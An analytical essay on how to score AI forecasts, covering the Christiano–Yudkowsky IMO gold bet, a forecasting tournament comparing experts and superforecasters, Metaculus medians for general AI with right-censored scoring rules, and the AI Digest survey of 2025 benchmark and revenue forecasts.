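The likelihood ratio favours the experts over the superforecasters by 3.7 to 1, so a reader who began at even odds between the groups should move to 79% for the experts. If no AI had won, the ratio would have favoured the superforecasters by 1.07 to 1 (0.977 to 0.914), and the same reader should have moved to 52% for the superforecasters.

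### Which gold medal?

Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast slightly different events. Christiano's forecast was for an AI "built before the IMO". The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems, required developers to open-source their systems before the contest. Yudkowsky objected to that condition and preferred to forecast "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". A system finished in October 2025 could therefore meet Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

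The difference mattered to people trading on the bet. Manifold, a platform where people trade with play money, has a market on it called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market's title ended "by 2025" until July 2024, when it changed to "by the end of 2025". In early 2025 traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could settle the question with a good result on the 2024 paper. One thought it could, if the model had never seen the problems. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest took place. The market was to resolve "yes" if either party to the bet acknowledged a success, and in Manifold's later record of the discussion, Christiano rules that only the 2025 contest would now count.

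Before that contest, he also posted a long set of rules:

- The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check, but partial credit wouldn't count.
- Its developers had to have chosen the software and settings before the contest, and could not change them after seeing the problems.
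- They could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, although the system itself could generate many candidate proofs and pick one.

He wrote that he would have given about 10% rather than 8% if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. That difference is small, but the ambiguity about the deadline could have changed the outcome.

The time limit had already ruled out a near miss in 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a silver-level score of 28. Its systems took up to three days on some problems, as a commenter under *AI achieves silver medal standard* pointed out. In 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI kept to the contest's time limit. The IMO's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and the IMO president confirmed its score of 35. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and required them to agree.

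*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who was wary of such results. He compared an AI company to the leader of a student team who might give the students days for each problem, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw if the attempts went badly. He said one can't fairly compare AI systems with each other or with human contestants unless their methods are disclosed beforehand. He is right about comparisons, but the bet was about whether any system could win gold, and one success settles that no matter how many companies failed without reporting it. Christiano's rules also covered the time limit and the choice among attempts.

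Other questions with almost the same title came out differently. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) keeps the open-source condition and was still open in September 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a market that relied on the Grand Challenge and a similar prize to decide the winner. In the latest trades shown there, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Manifold's market resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Someone could have cited whichever question suited them to report that "the markets" had been right or wrong about AI winning IMO gold.

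### Gold without the hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, came with a rule for choosing that problem before anyone had seen the exam. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead. Problem 6 was combinatorics in 2025, so it counted. Neither company's model solved it, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that no AI system earned even partial credit on it.

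So the same contest produced a "yes" on gold and a "no" on the hardest problem. Christiano's 4% on the second question earns a Brier score of 0.002 and a log penalty of 0.04, but the result can't count against Yudkowsky because he never gave a probability there. This is a pity, because that question was closer to Christiano's view. He explained in the comments that he was more confident that machines couldn't solve hard, unusual problems than that they couldn't win medals. A medal also depends on luck, since an AI had several contests to try and one of them might have an easy paper.

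Some commenters had predicted that a program might meet one condition but not the other, though they disagreed about which. One, a former jury member for a similar contest, argued that a program could already solve most geometry problems by brute calculation. He thought a specialised system might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper and still been nowhere near solving problem 6. Another thought a program was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold, because the problem the rule picked might be hard for people but easy for machines.

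The 2025 exam was unusual in having only one hard problem. In the difficulty ratings Epoch AI used, Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 contest and one rated 30 in May 2025. The five solutions therefore showed little new, except that a model could produce five complete proofs with one submission each and no gaps. Failing the sixth problem didn't show much either, since it ruled out only extremely fast progress. On an ordinary exam, which has two hard problems, the same two models might well have missed gold.

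None of this excuses the low probabilities, because the forecasters also had to estimate the chance of an easy paper, and Christiano had explicitly considered it. But these facts weaken the link between the milestone and the ability it stood for, so the ratio of 3.7 is somewhat weaker evidence about who understood AI than about who forecast the medal better.

A yes/no score leaves out how the medal was won, which was also informative. Christiano wrote in 2025 that he had mainly imagined losing because a traditional theorem-proving program won gold in a year when the threshold was 28 or lower. Instead, the threshold was 35 and the winners were language models writing in ordinary English. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats this as the real surprise, which seems right if OpenAI's description is accurate. Only forecasters who had predicted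 the method could be scored on it.

### What two to one settles

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit is a likelihood ratio of two, the ratio of Yudkowsky's 16% to Christiano's 8%. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, since the ratio of 92% to 84% is 1.10. After the gold, a reader who had started at even odds between the two should put 67% on Yudkowsky, while one who had started at 10 to 1 for Christiano should still favour him by 5 to 1.

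Christiano also wrote down how his own views would change. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI abilities, from 30% to about 50%. Few forecasters do this, and it allows a check. If a forecaster is consistent, their present belief is the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. Let x be his probability of transformative AI by 2040 after a "no":

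0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

This gives x = 0.237, so a "no" should have lowered his probability from 25% to just under 24%. The same calculation for a hard takeoff gives a fall from 30% to about 28%.

Christiano originally wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter objected that a factor of two was far too strong when neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested something closer to 1.05. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote with a caveat. He said the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

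This seems the correct way to read the number, if "model of AI" means a general view that yields many predictions. The 2-to-1 ratio applies to two stated probabilities. It applies to the worldviews behind them only as far as those worldviews determined the probabilities, and here they hardly did. In 2021, Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his probability within the week, without any news about AI, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He also said the bet had little bearing on several questions, including whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are working, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

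The bet's design also made it a weak test of the two forecasters. If 16% was the right probability, the question would favour Yudkowsky by an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. It would take nearly 70 independent questions like it to reach an expected 10 to 1 in his favour. Both men knew this was a problem. Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio of bets, and would have liked one where his own probability was nearer 50%. They also searched for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

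Making it a yes/no question also discarded some information. The commenter who objected to the factor of two said he would update more on a gold medal in 2022 than on one in 2025. That is sensible, because the medal came at the last contest in the window, and a forecaster who gave a probability for each year would have been scored on that timing.

### The tournament's other questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including the one about the IMO. In September 2025 the institute published a study of how accurate the forecasts on those 38 were. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. QuALITY, in the table, is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

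| Result | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but better language models drove all four. If one surprise about language models explains everything in the table, the four results together might be little stronger as evidence than one of them alone.

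Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did on some climate questions as well as on AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on those climate questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Someone could therefore make either group look more accurate by choosing which questions to count.

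The institute compared the participants with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, though they outperformed a sample of educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

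The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Good judgement improves the score very little on such questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to each of 50 unlikely events and a "no change" rule gives 0% to each. If none happens, the rule wins, with a total Brier score of 0 against 0.02. If exactly one happens, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated and the rule gave 0% to an event that happened, yet the totals are 0.98 and 1.00. In that second case, the log score would give the forecaster a total of 4.9 and the rule an infinite penalty.

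A "no change" rule that scores well on a mixed set of questions may therefore still be a poor guide to AI. It would have been badly wrong about the Olympiad, as it was about MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's second round. How hard the rule is to beat depends on how fast the quantity being forecast changes, so someone who forecasts AI progress should be compared with a baseline scored on AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a related adjustment, which gives less credit for doing well on easy questions and smaller penalties for doing badly on hard ones, so that people who answered different questions can be compared. The adjustment doesn't determine how much a forecast of hydrogen prices should count when judging someone who forecasts AI progress.

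### Choosing whom to trust about the long run

The organisers' larger purpose was to study forecasts of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of debate, with money for persuasive arguments, changed few minds. Their extinction forecasts can't be checked until 2100, so it would be useful if accuracy on short-run questions showed whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

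So far, participants with better short-run accuracy have not been consistently more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

I think this mainly reflects the questions. The people most and least concerned about AI risk largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a comment under the announcement. No outcome could favour either group on the questions where they agreed. The participants were also similar in accuracy, so much of the difference in their scores was probably luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. And a correlation over 38 questions about weapons, energy and AI could hide a stronger one among the AI questions alone.

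The finding still weakens two arguments for choosing between the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction and the experts' 6%. The superforecasters' better track record is weak support for their figure because it covered questions resolving within about two years, and on this tournament's short-run questions they did no better than the experts. That they badly underestimated AI in mathematics is a reason to doubt their views on how fast AI will improve over the next few years, but it doesn't show that the experts' figure is nearer the truth. The risk of extinction also depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and Olympiad results provide little evidence about either.

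The two groups also do not represent experts and forecasters in general. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The organisers tried one measure that doesn't require waiting. They call it intersubjective accuracy, and it measures how well a participant predicts the other participants' forecasts. People who did well on it gave lower estimates of every risk. This result is hard to interpret, because someone can be good at predicting other people's forecasts without knowing whether those forecasts are right.

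A better approach is to look for short-run questions on which people with opposing long-run views disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a later project with 22 people. The worried side gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical side gave 0.12%. The two sides searched together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still describes how to apply short-run track records to long-run questions as an open problem.

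The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

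## Metaculus questions on the date of general AI

Unlike the Olympiad bet, the best-known AI forecasts on Metaculus are still unresolved. Since 2020, users have been forecasting the date on which somebody will announce a "general" AI system, spreading their probability over dates as far off as 2200. People often quote the median of these forecasts as if it were a predicted date, but it is only the date by which they put the chance of an announcement at 50%, and it moves every few weeks.

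### What counts as "weakly general"

The question with the easier criteria is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its author, Anthony, opened it in January 2020. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the text, which requires a single system to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, from a contest in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell programs from people.
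- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

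The system must also be unified enough that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs combined into one system.

A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer is enough to show that a system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The resolution date is the day the developer first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes later.

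A second question, on the "first general AI system", is much stricter. In the version Longterm Wiki quotes, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and has judges who try to identify the machine. It must also do well on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and assemble a model car, which a language model can't do without a robot.

### Has it already happened?

Forecasters disagree about which of the four easier tests AI has yet to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

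Unlike a fixed exam, human judges can keep looking for a weakness until they find one. Blockchain News, a weak second-hand source, reported that by February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari test remained to be passed.

Under the SAT criterion, a strict judge could reject a system that easily passes the exam, because any large model trained on text from the web has probably been trained on more than ten SAT papers, and companies don't publish lists of their training data. A lenient judge could accept an existing language model that a company had trained further on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and one Atari game. It would be a single system and could talk about what it was doing, but few people would call it general.

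Announcements from AI companies don't settle the matter either. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of creating AGI, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this with the ARC Prize organisers' view that a top score on their benchmark doesn't prove AGI. Astra had nearly completed that benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Neither statement is about the four tests. For the Metaculus question to resolve, OpenAI would have to show or credibly claim that Astra passes them.

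Some forecasters seem to think that general AI has already arrived. In a copy of the question list from 26 October 2026, Metaculus gives 23 September 2026 as the lower quartile, the date by which the crowd sees a 25% chance of arrival. So a little over a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed. Old forecasts that nobody has updated could explain some of this. But four months earlier the lower quartile was 11 November 2026, and old forecasts can't move it earlier by themselves, so some people must have entered earlier dates.

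### A median that stayed two years away

Copies of the Metaculus pages make it possible to follow both medians.

| Date of copy | Median, weakly general AI | Years ahead | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.7 | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 2.0 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 |
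| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 | 8 November 2030 |

For a year, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. A consistent forecaster can produce this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that the crowd kept being wrong and moving its date back. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening every year, and that this chance puts the median two years ahead. A year without the event gives the forecaster no reason to change the yearly chance, so the median is still two years ahead, on a date one year later than before.

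The shift implied by the crowd's actual curve is even bigger. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast had quartiles of 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between each quartile and the median, the crowd gave a 34% chance of arrival by 20 June 2026. If it hadn't arrived by then, removing that 34% and finding the midpoint of the rest gives a new median of May 2029. The median that Metaculus displayed on 20 June 2026 was June 2028, eleven months earlier. On this rough calculation, the crowd expected faster AI progress than it had in July 2025, although its median had moved more than a year later.

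The stricter question also supports this reading. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its median moved about eight months earlier, while the weaker question's median moved ten months later. A general loss of confidence in AI progress wouldn't explain these opposite shifts, but doubts about whether anybody would run the Atari test, or how the judges would vote, might.

Between July and October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, which contradicts the claim that the date always moves later.

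Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a simpler question, gives a clearer case of a median date passing. It concerns learning the game in less than 30 minutes. A copy of the page from December 2024 showed a median of 27 July 2025. The question was still open on 5 November 2025, so that median was at least 101 days too early. By then the median had moved to 29 April 2026, a new forecast whose date had not yet passed.

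The latest median can't be proved wrong on the day someone quotes it, because its date is still in the future. Each dated snapshot can be checked later, so each needs its own score. A snapshot's probabilities still apply to the period it covered, even after the crowd replaces the forecast.

### Scoring a window that closed on "no"

Waiting for the event before scoring any forecasts would be a mistake, and it could take a long time. We can instead choose a closing date and use what we know on that day. If the event has happened by then, we know its date, but if it hasn't, the outcome is right-censored, meaning we know only that the date falls after the close. Doctors face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, as do engineers when a machine outlasts its warranty.

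Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasters who predict events too early. Taggart and colleagues found this when they scored forecasts of simulated product failures after four months, when about 21% of the products had failed. Scored on those failures alone, a forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early ranked above one with the same information and the correct probabilities. Early predictions look good among products that failed within four months, and the sample excludes the products still working, which would have counted against the early forecaster.

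Two scores avoid it, both of them penalties, so lower is better. Let F(s) be the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time s, f the matching density, and τ the closing date.

- The censored log score is −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t before the close. Otherwise it is −ln(1 − F(τ)), which grades the probability the forecaster had left for dates beyond the close.
- The threshold-weighted CRPS is ∫ (F(s) − 1[t ≤ s])² ds, taken from the start of the window to τ. It is the ordinary CRPS, except that it stops adding at the close.

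*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle behind both, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then apply an ordinary proper rule. All the probability beyond the closing date goes into a single outcome, "later". Two forecasters who gave the same probabilities up to that date therefore get the same score, even if one thinks "later" means 2035 and the other thinks it means "never".

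A variant called the survival-CRPS censors only the outcome. If the event hasn't happened by the close, penalties stop accumulating there. If it has happened, the score also penalizes probability placed on dates after the close. This gives forecasters a reason to shift probability earlier than they believe is right. With a close at two months, the survival-CRPS also ranked Taggart and colleagues' overly early forecaster first.

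The two invented forecasters from the beginning had medians 3 and 10 years away, and each assumed a constant yearly chance. The first row below is for a "no", meaning the milestone has not arrived when the window closes after two years. The second is for a milestone that arrives after exactly one year.

| Outcome | Log penalty, 3-year median | Log penalty, 10-year median | CRPS in years, 3-year median | CRPS in years, 10-year median |
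|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached in two years | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reached after one year | 1.70 | 2.74 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The faster forecaster gave a 63% chance that the milestone would take more than two years, for a penalty of −ln(0.63) = 0.46, and the slower one gave 87%, for a penalty of 0.14. The difference between the penalties corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.38 to 1 in favour of the slower view, so a reader who started at even odds should now give that view a 58% probability. The CRPS also favours the slower forecaster, by about a month. An arrival after one year would have favoured the faster view by 2.8 to 1.

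The closing date can determine which forecaster scores better. In the same simulation, one forecaster had good information but expected failures too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the first did better with a close at six months (0.380 against 0.440), and the second did better with a close at twelve (0.920 against 0.943). Both rankings are valid. The first forecaster was more useful to someone who only cared about the first six months. But someone who chooses the closing date after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the date should be pre-registered.

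### Why a median can be graded and a mean cannot

Many people publish a single date instead of a curve. Taggart and colleagues show that a fixed closing date still allows a fair score for a median, or for any other quantile, such as the date by which the forecaster sees a 90% chance of arrival. For a median, move both the forecast and the outcome back to the closing date if they lie beyond it, and take the distance between them. (Their version halves this, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

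If the median lies beyond the close and the event hasn't happened, the penalty is zero. A forecaster with a median of 2028 and one with a median of 2080 therefore both get a perfect score for a window that closes on a "no" in 2026. This is fair, since the evidence can't yet count against either median, but it makes a median alone a poor choice if you want a test soon. Publishing the lower quartile as well allows an earlier test, because it falls before the median.

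No score based only on what happens within a fixed time window can ensure that forecasters do best by reporting their true mean date. Suppose the window is ten years long and two forecasters both give a 90% chance of arrival in exactly one year. Anna puts the other 10% on year 12 and Ben puts it on year 40. Their medians are both one year, but Anna's mean is 2.1 years and Ben's is 4.9. They assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed during the window, so no score based on those observations can make 2.1 the best answer for Anna and 4.9 the best answer for Ben. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can avoid this problem.

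In July 2025, the Metaculus crowd put 1.5% of its probability for the arrival of weakly general AI after 2200. That tail adds at least 2.6 years to the mean wait, which is more than the wait until the median date, and nobody now alive will be able to check that part of the forecast. If a forecaster thinks there is any chance that the event will never happen, the mean is infinite.

### Giving each snapshot its own score

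The table uses earlier copies of the weakly general AI forecast to estimate the probability of arrival by a closing date of 26 October 2026. It spreads probability evenly between the published quartiles and, for June 2026, between the date of the copy and the lower quartile. For simplicity, it scores arrival by the closing date as a yes/no event.

| Snapshot | Chance of arrival by 26 October 2026 | Log penalty if "no" | Log penalty if "yes" |
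|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 20 June 2026 | 22% | 0.25 | 1.50 |

"The Metaculus forecast" therefore has no single score. The lower penalty in the "no" column doesn't prove that the crowd improved, because the June 2026 forecast had only four months left to cover. A fair comparison for the July 2025 snapshot would be another forecast from July 2025.

The "no" is also provisional. Right-censoring assumes we know on the closing date that the event hasn't happened, as we do when a patient in a survival study is still alive. An open Metaculus question is weaker evidence, because the judges could decide in 2028 that a system announced in September 2026 met the criteria, which would change the outcome from "no" to "yes" two years after the close. Anyone scoring these snapshots now would need to name a judge and a date for the ruling, which the original question doesn't do.

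The snapshots all concern one event, so scoring them separately doesn't make them independent tests. A hundred daily copies that fail together are hardly more informative than one. To avoid double counting when a forecaster keeps updating, a scorer can use each forecast only until the next one replaces it. The log penalty for each interval is then based on the probability the forecaster gave to the event not happening in that interval, given that it hadn't happened before. These penalties add up to a penalty for the whole record.

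The log score can also penalise a forecaster whose median keeps moving. With a constant yearly chance, a forecaster whose median is always two years ahead receives a log penalty of 0.35 for each year without the event, and one whose median is always ten years ahead receives 0.07. After ten years without the event, the totals are 3.47 and 0.69, which favours the second forecaster by 16 to 1, even though the first forecaster always moved the median date before it arrived. After one year the ratio is only 1.3 to 1, so the year in which the crowd's median stayed two years away was weak evidence against the crowd's forecast.

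### How Metaculus will score the question

Metaculus already uses a score very similar to the censored log score, but only at the edge of a question's range. If the date falls inside the range, the score depends on the forecaster's probability density at that date. If it falls beyond the upper bound, Metaculus treats the question as "Will the value be above the upper bound?" and scores the total probability the forecaster put above that bound. A question with an upper bound at the end of 2027 could therefore produce a proper score in January 2028 even if the event had not happened, but the upper bound for the question on weakly general AI is 2200.

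Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over time. Each prediction stands until the forecaster replaces it and counts in proportion to how long it stood. Metaculus gives an example on its baseline scale, where chance scores 0 and a perfect yes/no forecast scores 100. A forecaster makes no prediction on the first of five days, then predicts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80% on the other four. The answer is "yes", so the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, and the average is 27.

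Metaculus gives zeros to the days after an early "yes", as in its Moon-landing example. The zeros look like a punishment for being right, but a small example shows why they are needed. A question runs for two years, and the event has a 20% chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. An honest forecaster says 36% during the first year. Suppose that Metaculus averaged only over the time before the event, and that an early "yes" came at the end of the first year.

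- In the 20% of cases with an early "yes", the first-year forecast would make up the whole score.
- In the 16% of cases with a "yes" in the second year, it would make up half the score.
- In the 64% of cases with a "no", it would also make up half.

The weight on "yes" would be 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28, and the weight on "no" would be 0.32. The best first-year answer would be 0.28/0.60, or 47%, although the forecaster believes 36%. With the zeros included, the first year always makes up half the score, so the weights become 0.18 and 0.32 and the best answer is 36% again. Metaculus describes this as treating each day as a separate question whose weight nobody can change afterwards.

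On the weakly general AI question, nearly all of the values averaged into a forecaster's score would be zeros. The question opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200. If the event happened on the October 2026 median date, 3 September 2027, about 4% of the question's lifetime would have passed. Metaculus caps the baseline score of a date forecast at 183, so even someone who had held the best possible forecast from the first day would average less than 8. The zeros would not change the ranking of forecasters, since everyone gets the same ones, but the average would combine what a person believed in 2020 with what they believed in 2027.

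Metaculus's spot score is based only on the prediction standing at a set time. For this question, that time was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened.

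## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, wrote eleven questions about benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities, company revenue and public opinion as of 31 December 2025. These questions had a fixed end date, unlike the Metaculus questions on general AI, which may stay open for decades. The same people could answer all eleven, so forecasts of benchmarks can be compared with forecasts of what happens outside the laboratory.

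### Who took part

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tests the forecasts of a fairly small community of people who expect AI to advance quickly and worry about it.

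Every question was optional. For a quantity, respondents entered a median and, optionally, an 80% credible interval. For a yes/no event, they entered a probability. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the group's forecast as the median of everyone's medians.

A leaderboard also ranked entrants, with scores from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI doesn't give the formula, but the average scores it reports are close to zero, which suggests that the formula compared each entrant with the others. Eli Lifland, one of the Hypermind forecasters, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. But some of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project competed under their own names, so an outside judge would have been better.

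### The results

RE-Bench comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Question | Figure given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
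| SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |
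| OpenAI reports Medium risk or higher: cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI reports Medium risk or higher: model autonomy | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI reports High risk or higher: CBRN | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI reports High risk or higher: persuasion | Medium | 40% | Annulled |

The median benchmark forecasts look good except for Cybench. The group was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, as was the scenario *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems in that benchmark had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. For the median forecast of 88% to be correct, a single system would therefore have had to solve more problems than all those models combined.

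Outside the benchmarks, the group underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by almost 1.4 percentage points. A forecast of no change in public concern would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The typical respondent expected human-level AI by 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project says that, taken naively, this puts the world roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Accuracy on benchmarks therefore gives no reason to prefer the earlier date. Epoch AI also points out that people can expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. High benchmark scores in 2025 don't count against that view.

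### A new model in the middle of the survey

On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Forecasters who had already answered had given a median prediction below 24% for the score a year later.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual 40.7%, and the median after it was about 10 points too high, which puts the early group near 10% and the later group near 50%. Only the two groups combined give the accurate median of 40%. About a third of the people on the leaderboard (138 of 413) had entered before the announcement. If nearly all of them forecast less than 40%, the combined median was roughly the lower quartile of the later group. If AI Digest had opened the survey three weeks later, the median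 might well have been 50%, and the group would have looked too optimistic.

The organisers could have prevented this by writing, before the survey opened, "If a company announces a new record while the survey is open, we will report the forecasts made before and after it separately." They did publish separate rankings, which show how much the later entrants gained. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and 8th among the early entrants. Early entrants therefore took 8 of the top 41 places, but would have been expected to take about 14 if timing had made no difference.

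The announcement also left forecasters unsure which baseline to use. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Human programmers can't check five attempts against the hidden tests and submit the one that passes. Epoch AI nevertheless lists 71.7% as the baseline after o3. Some respondents still used 55%, probably because the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

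On FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting figure of 24%, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The question could have made the starting figure comparable with the result by counting only Epoch AI's scores for both.

### Baselines that were out of date

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The $4.7 billion baseline combined OpenAI's figure for August 2024 with later estimates for Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

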